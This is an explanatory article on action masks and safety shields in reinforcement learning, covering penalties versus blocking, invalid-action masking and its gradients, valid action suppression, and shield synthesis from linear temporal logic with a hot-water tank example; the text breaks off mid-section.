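# Action masking and safety shields in reinforcement learning

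## What action masks and shields are

Action masks and safety shields are components that restrict what a reinforcement-learning agent can do. They sit between the agent and its environment, and at every step they determine the *permitted set*, the actions that the agent may take in its current state. An action mask is a yes/no list over the agent's actions, and every action marked "no" gets a probability of zero before the agent chooses. A shield computes the permitted set from a formal statement of the allowed behaviour (the *specification*) and a model of the environment, and enforces it while the agent runs. Masks are common in agents that play complicated video games, where they remove moves that the rules forbid. Shields come from the formal verification of hardware and software, and are usually used to prevent harm, such as a collision.

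### Reinforcement learning with a delivery drone

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, explains it with a drone that has to deliver a package without hitting anything, on a map of square cells. The drone's *state* is the cell it occupies. Its *actions* are to fly north, east, south or west. After each action, the environment moves the drone to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that is positive at the target, slightly negative for every step on the way, and negative for a collision.

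The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Wind makes the outcome of an action uncertain. When the drone flies north from cell 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability p, and the wind carries it into the building in 5B with probability 1 − p. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models this with states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and rewards. The agent usually does not know those probabilities, and a *model-free* agent does not estimate them. It observes the results of its actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high returns.

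The agent has to explore. A drone that always repeated the best route found so far might never discover a shorter one. Training therefore includes actions whose consequences the agent does not yet know, which at the start are nearly all of them.

### Penalties, cost limits and blocking

The simplest way for designers to keep the drone clear of buildings is through the reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the penalised reward as r − λc, where c measures the harm an action does and the weight λ sets how much that harm counts. The designers have to tune λ, and the penalty doesn't guarantee safety. If λ is too small, the drone will learn to deliver faster even if that means a few crashes.

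A *constrained MDP* accounts for safety problems such as collisions in a cost function separate from the reward. The task is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is essentially the probability of failure, so designers can state the limit as, for example, one crash in 10,000 flights.

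Unlike a prohibition, the limit applies to an average over many runs, so individual runs can exceed it. *ProSh* (2025), a paper on probabilistic shielding, gives an example with a cost limit of 0.5. The best policy within the limit picks each of two actions half of the time and earns an average reward of 0.5 at an average cost of exactly 0.5. A single run that begins with the riskier action can cost more than 0.5, so a classic shield would block that action and could never reach the same reward. Whether this counts against the shield depends on what the cost represents. Limiting the average makes sense for battery use. It doesn't make sense for a drone's minimum altitude, which Kushwaha and colleagues list among the constraints that must hold at every step, because a drone that flies too low on one flight can hit the ground, even if it stays high enough on all the others.

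Blocking acts on the action itself. The command never reaches the environment, whatever the policy and however much reward the action would have brought.

This matters most at the start of training. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. A penalty cannot deter an agent that has never received it. Cost limits have the same weakness in many of the usual algorithms, which raise λ when the measured cost exceeds d and lower it when the cost falls below d, so the penalty for a crash increases only after crashes have happened. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, class both methods as soft constraints, which leave the agent free to explore every action and "can be unsafe during training, especially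 initially".

Saunders and colleagues tried the alternative on three Atari games, in which they declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, for instance, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. For the first four and a half hours a human watched the agent and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and then a classifier that had learned from the human's decisions took over. In Pong and Space Invaders the agent caused no catastrophes at all and still played well. An agent without any oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. (In Road Runner the classifier missed some cases, and blocking reduced the death rate by a factor of 50 without bringing it to zero.)

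A comparison agent received penalties but no blocking. In Pong the penalty was larger than the highest return possible in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent's catastrophe rate dropped and then levelled off above zero, which Saunders and colleagues attributed to forgetting. They could count the blocked agent's attempts without harm. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3 long after it had mastered the game, and its attempts became rarer only when they froze the network. Penalties do not always fail this way. In a simulated drone task in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid another aircraft and ended with a reward similar to the shielded agent's, but it accumulated violations while learning, whereas the shielded agent had none.

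Only blocking protects early exploration when a model-free agent starts from scratch in the real environment. An agent could instead make its early mistakes in a simulator or begin by imitating a human. Saunders and colleagues think neither is enough alone, because simulators are poor where people are involved and further training can undo a safe starting policy. They are more hopeful about agents that learn a model of the world and could predict that an untried action is dangerous. Unlike penalties, blocking requires a person or system to recognise a bad action before it happens. Soft constraints need no explicit model of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues consider this their main advantage, and it makes soft constraints attractive where mistakes do no great damage.

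### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

An *invalid* action is one that the environment would reject. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the examples of walking into a wall and buying an item without enough gold. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player can issue the move command only after selecting a unit; *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced a research environment for the game, treats any attempt to use an unavailable action as an error. In the team battle game Dota 2, an action with an invalid target does nothing, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The rules of the game determine which actions are invalid, so a programmer can often list them exactly. Invalid actions only waste a step, so the reason to mask them is to speed up learning.

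An *unsafe* action, by contrast, is one that the environment will carry out but that may cause harm. The drone can fly north from 4A, for example, but it may hit a building. The environment's rules don't mark such actions in advance, so the designers have to decide what counts as harm and predict which actions lead to it. Whether moving into a wall is unsafe depends on the environment, since a game character that walks into a wall stays where it was, while a drone that flies into one breaks.

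An action can be bad without being unsafe. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) limits safety blocking to catastrophic actions, whose consequences are orders of magnitude worse than those of ordinary mistakes, and lets the agent take suboptimal actions while it learns. For example, a shield does not need to stop a drone from taking a pointless detour.

Masks are mostly used for invalid actions and shields for unsafe ones, but the mechanisms don't require this division. For example, a designer who knows that a particular manoeuvre is dangerous can exclude it with a mask.

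### Whitelists of actions, blacklists of outcomes

Masks and shields both restrict the agent to a whitelist of permitted actions. They differ in where the whitelist comes from.

With a mask, the designers write the rule for each action directly. *Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark, makes "move" available while friendly units are alive and "attack" while enemies are present. OpenAI's developers gave their Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, simple filters that check, for instance, whether a spell is still recharging or a valid target is nearby. Such rules can be coarse. OpenAI Five's filters decided whether an attack was available, but the agent could still aim it at an invalid target. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which describes a training environment for a simpler strategy game, calls this a partial mask and contrasts it with a full one that also covers the details of each action.

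For the drone, nobody could write a rule by hand for every combination of cell, wind and nearby aircraft. The basic method in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* has the same difficulty. It stores each state-action pair that the human has blocked, which is not enough when there are infinitely many pairs and the program has to generalise.

To build a shield, designers usually start with outcomes instead. They mark the states that count as violations, here the cells with buildings, and an algorithm works backwards through the model to find the actions that could lead to them. Cell 4A contains no building, but from there the wind can push the drone into 5B whether it heads north or east, so the shield also blocks actions that might take the drone to 4A. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give a similar example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, where a car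 heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

The list of permitted actions is therefore only as reliable as the list of forbidden outcomes and the model behind it. If a drone's designers mark buildings as obstacles but forget power lines, the shield will let the drone fly into power lines. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield will not keep the agent out of a state the model wrongly counts as harmless, and that ruling out every state marked "collision" cannot make the drone's vision system classify an obstacle correctly.

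Shields also block some safe actions by design. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the actions a method can verify as safe are a subset of those that really are safe, because verification considers more possible futures than the real system would produce. Since a shield blocks any action that hasn't been verified as safe, it can accurately be called a whitelist of actions. The term is misleading for outcomes, because the shield allows any outcome that nobody thought to forbid.

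### Origins

The idea of an outside component that switches actions on and off is older than deep reinforcement learning. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) set out a control theory for systems that move from one discrete event to the next, such as production lines and communication networks. A supervisor observes the events so far and enables or disables what may happen next. Some events are uncontrollable, so the supervisor can stop a machine from taking a new part but not from breaking down. The task is to find the largest set of behaviours that stays legal whichever uncontrollable events occur, so that the supervisor restricts the system no more than necessary.

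Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, illustrates this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can close every door but one. It must give both animals as much freedom as possible while ensuring that they never meet and can always return to their starting rooms. In the solution, once either animal has left its starting room, the supervisor keeps the other shut in its own. The supervisor already works like a shield, in that it allows only a permitted set of actions and assumes the worst case for everything outside its control.

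*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) introduced the runtime shield for reactive systems, meaning hardware and controllers that must respond to every input without delay. These systems can be too complex to verify in full, so the paper proposed attaching a small component that checks a few critical properties and corrects the output "only if necessary, and as little as possible". Some earlier enforcement methods halted a faulty program or delayed its actions until they were known to be safe, but neither is possible for a system that must respond at once.

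One example of a shielded system is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are briefly red before green passes from one road to the other. A controller that kept every light red forever would satisfy all three rules, but no traffic would move. Keeping traffic moving is the job of the underlying controller, so the shield should interfere with that controller as little as possible.

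Alshiekh and colleagues applied a shield to a learning agent instead of a hardware design. Because the agent acts on an environment with its own dynamics, the shield needs both a specification and an *abstraction*, a simplified model that must include all of the real environment's safety-relevant behavior. The shield can either give the agent the permitted actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and replace it if it isn't permitted.

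Masks were introduced with much less explanation. *StarCraft II* covers them in a few sentences. The game supplies a list of available actions at each step, and the agent rules out the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes its filters in an appendix, although the agent faced up to 1,837,080 combinations of action and parameters. When Huang and Ontañón began studying masking, they knew of no detailed description of it and remarked that earlier work seemed to treat it as an "auxiliary detail".

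Shields can now run on software built for action masking. In the drone experiments in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agents used a standard learning algorithm that accepts a mask, and a shield supplied the mask.

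## Masking invalid actions

A policy network has one output for each action that exists anywhere in the environment. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of outputs cannot change from state to state, so a program cannot delete the outputs for actions that are invalid in the current state. A mask leaves the network as it is and changes the calculation that turns its outputs into probabilities.

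### From scores to probabilities to a gradient

The network outputs unnormalised scores called *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total: πᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ). The program then draws an action at random with those probabilities. To mask an action, the program replaces its logit with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before applying softmax. This makes the action's probability practically zero and increases the others so that they still sum to 1.

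Huang and Ontañón work through an example with four actions, a₀ to a₃, and a single step. Every action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All four logits are 1.0, so each action has a probability of 0.25. If a₂ is invalid, masking changes the logits to [1, 1, −10⁸, 1] and the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

The mask also changes what the agent learns from the step. A *policy gradient* algorithm adjusts the network to make the chosen action more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. With softmax, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability is 1 − π for its own logit and −π for every other logit, where π is the probability of that logit's action. If the agent chose a₀, the gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] without the mask and [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33] with it. The agent could not have chosen a₂, so the outcome carries no information about a₂, and the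 update does not change its logit.

A program can also apply softmax first, set the excluded probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two methods give the same policy. Both methods require at least one valid action. If all four actions in the example were masked, all four logits would be −10⁸, softmax would give each a probability of 0.25, and the agent would pick an invalid action. Hou and colleagues suggest adding a "do nothing" action that is always valid.

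### Why the masked gradient is valid

Policy gradient algorithms rely on a theorem that requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's parameters. Huang and Ontañón prove that a masked policy still meets this requirement. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are too, and the theorem applies to the masked policy. The set of invalid actions can differ between states, but it does not depend on the parameters, so adjusting the parameters never causes a jump in the probabilities.

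The proof covers an agent that uses the masked probabilities both to choose an action and to compute the gradient. An implementation can easily make the mistake of drawing the action from the masked probabilities but computing the gradient from the unmasked ones, which Huang and Ontañón call *naive* masking. In the example, the update would then be [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25], as if a₂ had been available and the agent had not chosen it. This does little harm here, since lowering the logit of an invalid action is reasonable. But after a negative return, the same calculation would raise the logit of a₂, an invalid action that the agent never tried.

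Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Huang and Ontañón trained their agents with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm designed to keep each change to the policy small. Naive masking made the policy change far more between updates than any other method they tested, and they warned that it might do badly on harder tasks. Hou and colleagues later found that the naive and standard masked gradients differ by a term that acts on the probabilities of the invalid actions. They argue that the naive gradient is valid because it improves both the masked and the unmasked policy. An agent that will always have its mask gains little from improving the unmasked policy, so the standard masked gradient is the simpler choice for it.

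### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón also ran the experiment that later work usually cites to show the advantage of masks over penalties. It uses small networks and μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent has to harvest resources, and it receives a reward of 1 when a worker collects a resource and another 1 when the worker brings it back to base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

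An action in this game has eight components, including the unit to command, the type of action and the target of an attack. The network scores the options for each component separately, so on the largest map it needs 1,188 logits instead of one for each of several billion combinations. The first component can be any cell on the map, but usually only two cells contain a unit that the agent can command. A random choice selects one of them with probability 2/16 on a 4×4 map and 2/576 on a 24×24 map. The workers start close to the resources on every map, so the larger maps mainly add invalid actions.

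The mask covered only the choice of unit and the attack target. Agents without a mask received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. Each setting had four training runs of 500,000 steps with different random seeds. The table gives the average return at the end of training.

| Map | Chance of picking a valid unit at random | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Naive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
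| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 59.61 |
| 10×10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 24×24 | 0.3% | 40 | 0.5 | 38.5 |

Huang and Ontañón attribute the surprising figure of 59.61 to the agent with the naive mask learning to cross the smallest map and harvest additional resources on the other side. On the largest map, naive masking took 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for the standard mask.

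The penalised agents failed in two ways. With a penalty of 0 on the largest map, about 198 of the 200 actions in an episode selected a cell without a valid unit, so the agent did almost nothing. With a penalty above 0, the agents mostly stopped issuing invalid actions but still harvested almost nothing, because they had learned to avoid penalties before finding any reward. The largest penalty performed worst, with a return of zero even on the smallest map, and Huang and Ontañón think it discouraged exploration. The masked agents found their first reward within the first 0.1% of training on every map.

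Four runs per setting is a small sample, but the gap between 40 and 1 is too large to be due to chance. The result applies to environments where nearly every action is invalid. On the 4×4 map, where a random choice was valid one time in eight, a penalty of 0.01 did as well as the mask but needed more training.

A mask that removes only some of the invalid actions may not help much. *Gym-μRTS* tested this on the full game, in which agents also build armies and fight. Masking only the action types made little difference, but masking the types and all their parameters improved the agent considerably. After about 60 hours of training on a single machine with the full mask, a better network and more varied opponents, the best agent won 91% of its games against 13 scripted and search-based bots.

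### How training without a mask suppresses valid actions

Unmasked training is difficult partly because the agent wastes steps on invalid actions. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identified another cause, which they call *valid action suppression*.

Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and descend it, and the action "descend" works only on the staircase. In the corridor, "descend" wastes a turn and earns a lower return than walking on, so each update lowers its logit. The network uses the same weights for every state, so the logit also falls at the staircase, where the agent has never been. When the agent first gets there, it hardly ever tries "descend".

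Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for policies whose logits are linear in a vector of features, l(s, a) = φ(s)·wₐ. In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the activations of the last layer before the output. The bound concerns an action a and a state s* in which a is valid but which the agent has not yet visited. It has two conditions:

1. In every visited state, a is invalid, and its expected return is lower than that of the best valid action by some positive margin.
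2. The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s*) has a positive dot product with a weighted average of the visited features. Each state's weight is π(a|s)·|A(s, a)|, where the *advantage* A(s, a) is the expected return of a minus the policy's average in that state.

Each update then lowers the logit of a in s* by the learning rate times that dot product. If all n actions start with equal probability and these reductions sum to K, the probability of a in s* is at most e^(−K)/n. With 20 actions, the probability starts at 0.05 and is at most about 0.0003 once K reaches 5, so the agent would try to descend at most about once in 3,000 turns on the staircase.

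The proof uses the fact that the updates to the n logits in any state add up to zero, so when the logit of a falls by K, the others rise by K in total. Because the exponential function is convex, the softmax denominator then stays at or above its initial value, while the numerator for a shrinks by a factor of e^K.

The first condition is weaker than the proof needs. An update lowers an action's logit only if the action is worse than the policy's *average*, and an invalid action can be worse than the best valid one but still better than the average. If most of the valid moves lead into lava, for example, an action that does nothing is better than the agent's average behaviour, and its logit will rise. The bound applies once the policy is good enough that wasting a turn is worse than its average. A penalty lowers the advantage of invalid actions, so the bound applies earlier and suppression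 is faster from then on. This may be another reason why the largest penalty did so badly in μRTS, though Huang and Ontañón did not measure suppression.

Zabounidis and colleagues measured this suppression of valid actions in two games. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors, an agent needs the "descend" action to get from one floor to the next. Without a mask, the probability of descending when it was possible fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million steps. Invalid actions in Craftax have no effect, so the suppression occurred without any explicit penalty. In a MiniHack task with 11 actions, where the agent has to get through a series of rooms, the unmasked agent's probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Masked agents kept both probabilities between about 0.5 and 1.

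The theorem assumes fixed features, but a real network's features change as it learns. To see whether the second condition is realistic, Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's activations in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was invalid. The correlation was 0.8 or higher in masked agents and about 0.3 for "descend" in unmasked agents, which still leaves some overlap.

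In these games, suppression mostly just delayed learning. Unmasked agents recovered after finding enough staircases by chance to relearn the value of descending. After a billion steps of Craftax, the largest network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent finished very slightly ahead, and in MiniHack nearly all agents ended close to the maximum. An agent with a smaller training budget, or one that needs several rare actions in a row, might not recover in time.

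*Entropy regularization*, a common way to keep an agent exploring, guarantees little protection against suppression at ordinary settings. It adds a bonus, weighted by a coefficient β, for keeping the action probabilities spread out. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Zabounidis and colleagues derived a lower bound on the suppressed probability of exp(−r/(β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, the bound is e^(−10,000). A larger β raises the bound but makes the agent act more randomly everywhere.

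In the version for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues are more pessimistic about entropy regularization, which they describe as "reactive rather than preventive". The entropy bonus has no direct effect in states the agent has not visited, and it counteracts suppression only after the agent reaches a state where the action's probability is already small. A mask avoids the problem because an excluded action contributes nothing to the gradient in the corridor, so no suppression carries over to the staircase.

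### Masking in value-based methods

In *value-based* agents, masking limits which value estimates the agent compares, since there are no action probabilities to mask. The best-known example, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates Q(s, a), the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The masked version in *No Prior Mask* (Zhong, Yang and Zhao, 2023) takes the valid action with the highest estimate. A DQN also sometimes picks random actions to explore. In *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on obstacle avoidance, the agent draws these from the allowed actions too.

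A DQN also needs the mask during learning. It trains its estimate for the current step towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The maximum should cover only the actions that are valid in s′. Suppose the valid actions there have estimates of 2 and 3, and an invalid action has an estimate of 10. The agent never takes the invalid action, so no experience corrects the 10. With a reward of 0 and γ = 0.9, the correct target is 2.7, but without the mask it is 9, and the error spreads to earlier states. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) sets the estimates of infeasible actions to minus infinity both when the agent chooses an action and when the program computes the training loss.

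Despite its similar name, strategy masking is closer to a penalty than to an action mask, because it changes the agent's incentives and not its available actions. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) split the reward into components and mask some of them. They trained agents on the bluffing card game Coup with separate rewards for winning, lying, challenging and baiting, then set the weight of the lying component to zero or below. The agents lied less, but they could still lie at every turn.

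### Where masks come from

Some games, such as StarCraft II, supply a list of the available actions. For other games, someone has to write rules for which actions are valid. For Craftax, Zabounidis and colleagues hand-coded the preconditions of all 43 actions to mirror the game's logic. Descending, for instance, requires standing on a ladder and having killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. Their rules also require a valid action to be safe, so the mask stops the agent from walking into lava, which the game allows.

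In industry, a formal model of the process may already specify which actions are valid. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) models a factory as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens representing jobs and machines move from place to place. Each move has a guard function that returns 1 if the move is allowed and 0 otherwise. The agent's actions are these moves, so the guards' values form the mask. When a machine breaks down, the simulator also masks the moves that depend on it.

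Lassoued and colleagues also tried teaching the scheduling rules to the network, so that it would depend less on the mask. They added the total probability of the invalid actions, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training loss. This penalty lowers the probability of invalid actions by changing weights that the network shares across states, so it could also suppress those actions in states where the agent will need them. They kept the ordinary mask for breakdowns, which are external events with no rule to learn.

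When nobody can write down the rules for which actions are valid, a program may be able to learn them. *No Prior Mask* removes actions that turn out to be redundant, and *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) masks actions based on estimates of their causal effects. Zabounidis and colleagues train a classifier to predict which actions are valid, mainly so that the agent can later run without the hand-coded mask.

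In other cases the rules are known, but checking them takes a lot of computation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of designing a building, where each action refines the design and checking whether the result meets the constraints may take extensive simulations, so checking every possible design in advance is infeasible. The usual alternative is to penalize invalid actions, which they consider a fundamentally flawed way to learn the mask. An agent may need to try an action many times to estimate its reward, which can vary between attempts, but a single attempt is enough to learn whether the action is valid, because validity does not vary.

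One method assumes that an action's validity depends on the sign of a linear score, which is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action. The weights are unknown, but trying an action reveals its exact score. The agent keeps every set of weights that fits its observations so far, and it treats an action as certainly valid or certainly invalid when all of those sets give the score the same sign. If the agent never takes an action it has classed as certainly invalid, it makes at most d mistakes, however many states and actions there are.

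The timing of those mistakes matters too, because in this model an invalid action ends the episode. Reboul and colleagues describe a case in which the agent can test an action at the start and risk the whole episode's reward, or take a slightly less rewarding route and test an equivalent action at the last step, when little reward is at risk. An algorithm that always assumes the best about untested actions keeps testing at the start, so they propose one that plans its tests. Since the agent learns the mask by making mistakes, the approach suits simulated designs better than real drones.

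### When the mask excludes a good action

If a mask permits an invalid action, the agent wastes a step and can learn to avoid the action, but if the mask excludes a useful action, the agent never tries it and cannot learn its value. An action that training has made unlikely can recover if the agent happens to try it, but a masked action has a probability of zero for as long as the mask stays in place, so further training will not correct the error. Designers who are unsure whether to mask an action should therefore leave it available if the only risk is that it is invalid, and mask it if it could be dangerous, because permitting it even once can cause harm.

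The risk grows when designers use masks to enforce advice as well as rules. Stappert and colleagues tested such masks on three business problems, excluding valid actions that human experts would consider poor. The advice helped in two of them. In a car factory's paint shop, where the agent reorders cars to avoid changing colours, masks that enforced sensible moves roughly halved colour changes when the buffer was largest. In the second problem, the agent could switch off the air conditioning at most three times a day to keep electricity use below a limit. Without a mask, it failed in every test. When the mask allowed switching off only at times of high forecast demand, the agent succeeded in every test with perfect forecasts and in 61% with moderately noisy ones.

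The third problem was ordering stock. A standard rule of thumb is to order enough to bring stock and pending deliveries up to a fixed level, and one of the masks allowed only orders close to that amount. When each lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one period, and delivery times varied, this mask reduced the average cost from 8.31 without a mask to 7.93. When a lost sale cost only as much as storage, it raised the average cost from 3.27 to 3.56, and a mask that forbade ordering less than the rule-of-thumb amount raised it to 3.79. The rule is close to optimal only when lost sales are expensive. When they cost less, the masks excluded better orders that the unmasked agent found. A mask built from the rules of a game avoids this problem because the rewards don't affect which moves are possible.

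## Computing a shield from a safety rule

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank to show how to compute the actions a shield permits. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres of water enter the tank per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and the agent cannot control how much. Once a second, the agent decides whether the valve should be open or closed.

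The agent's task is to save energy. A heater keeps the water warm, and the agent has to learn how its consumption depends on the water level, because the designers don't know. They do know the safety requirements. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out. Because of the three-second rule, an agent that opens the valve commits itself to three seconds of inflow, which may make a nearly full tank overflow.

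### Writing the rule in linear temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for rules about sequences of events. Its building blocks are statements that are either true or false at each time step, such as "open" (the valve is open) or "level < 100". The usual logical symbols combine them: ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". Four more operators refer to time:

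- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that.

The specification for the tank has four parts, joined by "and":

```
G(level > 0)
G(level < 100)
G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
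```

In the third line, "open ∧ X close" describes a valve that is open now and closed one step later. Whenever this happens, the valve must also be closed two and three steps from now, so it stays closed for at least three seconds. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

Many safety rules are simpler. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) write collision avoidance for a robot as G(¬collide). They note that many useful specifications have this form, "always" followed by a condition without temporal operators, and that this makes a shield easier to compute. The first two lines of the tank's specification also have this form. The other two don't, because whether the agent may close the valve now depends on when the agent opened it.

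LTL treats "level < 100" as a single true-or-false statement with no arithmetic inside it, so designers have to sort the possible water levels into a finite number of labels. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) describes this as the main weakness of earlier shielding methods, since most real systems work with richer data. Its method allows statements about numbers in the specification and translates the result into an ordinary LTL specification, which a controller can satisfy if and only if a controller can satisfy the original. Corsi and colleagues use this technique for robots with continuous sensor readings.

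### From the rule to a safety automaton

The tank's specification is a *safety property*, a rule that something bad never happens. More precisely, a rule is a safety property if every run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, a run in which the tank overflows is unacceptable no matter what happens afterward.

Rules with a deadline are safety properties too. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. If the drone is still on its way in minute 31, it has permanently broken the rule. Without the deadline, "the drone eventually reaches its target" is a *liveness property*. No finite flight is enough to violate it, and enforcing it requires more than the method described here.

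Any violation of a safety property shows up within finitely many steps, so a simple program called a *safety automaton* can detect it. The automaton has a finite number of states and updates its state at every step based on the current label and action. It enters an error state if and only if the run violates the specification. Standard algorithms can check whether an LTL formula is a safety property and, if it is, construct the automaton.

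The automaton for the tank has six states besides the error state. In three of them, the valve has been open for one second, two seconds, or at least three seconds. The other three are the same for a closed valve. If the valve has been open for one or two seconds, closing it leads to the error state. After three seconds, the agent may close it or leave it open. The automaton stores only as much of the past as the rule requires, so the same state covers a valve that has been open for three seconds or three hours.

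The automaton distinguishes only three water levels: below 1 litre, between 1 and 99 litres, and above 99 litres. It counts the first and last as violations, so it is one litre stricter than the formula at each end.

### Describing what the environment can do

A safety automaton detects an overflow only once it has happened. To prevent one, the shield uses the abstraction to determine what could happen next.

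Alshiekh and colleagues divide the tank's water level into 100 one-litre ranges, each of which is a state of the abstraction. With the valve closed, nothing flows in and at most 1 litre flows out each second, so the level stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and at most 1 litre flows out each second, so the level stays the same or rises by up to 2 litres.

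The abstraction must include every change in the water level that the real tank can produce. It omits the heater and contains no probabilities, so the designers don't need to know how often people draw hot water. In the formal definition, the abstraction is itself an automaton with an error state, and no run of the real environment may take it there. The abstraction may also include changes that never occur in reality, which can make the shield stricter than necessary but can't make it unsafe.

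An abstraction can be much simpler than the environment. In one experiment, a simulated car drives around a block in a 480 × 480 pixel area and must not hit a wall. The shield receives only the signals from eight sensors around the car, each of which triggers when a wall is less than 60 pixels away. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent learns from images of the screen, while the shield receives the submarine's depth, its oxygen supply and the number of divers on board. It needs these values to enforce two rules: the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without divers while it still has enough oxygen.

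### Combining them into a game

The next step treats safety as a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses an action, and then the environment chooses any outcome that the abstraction allows. The environment wins if it ever causes a violation. An agent that can win even when the environment always picks the worst outcome is safe whichever allowed outcomes occur. This worst-case view gives unlikely outcomes the same weight as likely ones, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that it may be overly conservative. Shields that tolerate a small risk use probabilities instead.

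Each state of the game combines a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction, for example "the valve has been open for two seconds, and the level is between 40 and 41 litres". With 6 automaton states and 100 level ranges, there are 600 combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations of the rule into a single error state and add one further state, for a total of 602.

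They call the additional state the *paradise state*. The game enters it when the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, and the agent then wins. Without this state, the environment could win at any time by adding 50 litres in one second, and no action would ever be safe. The agent therefore only has to stay safe in environments that match the abstraction, so the safety guarantee does not cover a real tank that behaves differently.

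### Working backwards from violations

A state is *dangerous* if the environment can force a violation from there, whatever the agent does. To find these states, the algorithm starts with a list of the states that violate the rule, then adds every state in which each of the agent's actions could lead to a state already on the list. It repeats this until it reaches a *fixed point*, where another round would add nothing new.

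For the tank, this is short enough to do by hand in whole litres, with levels from 1 to 99 allowed.

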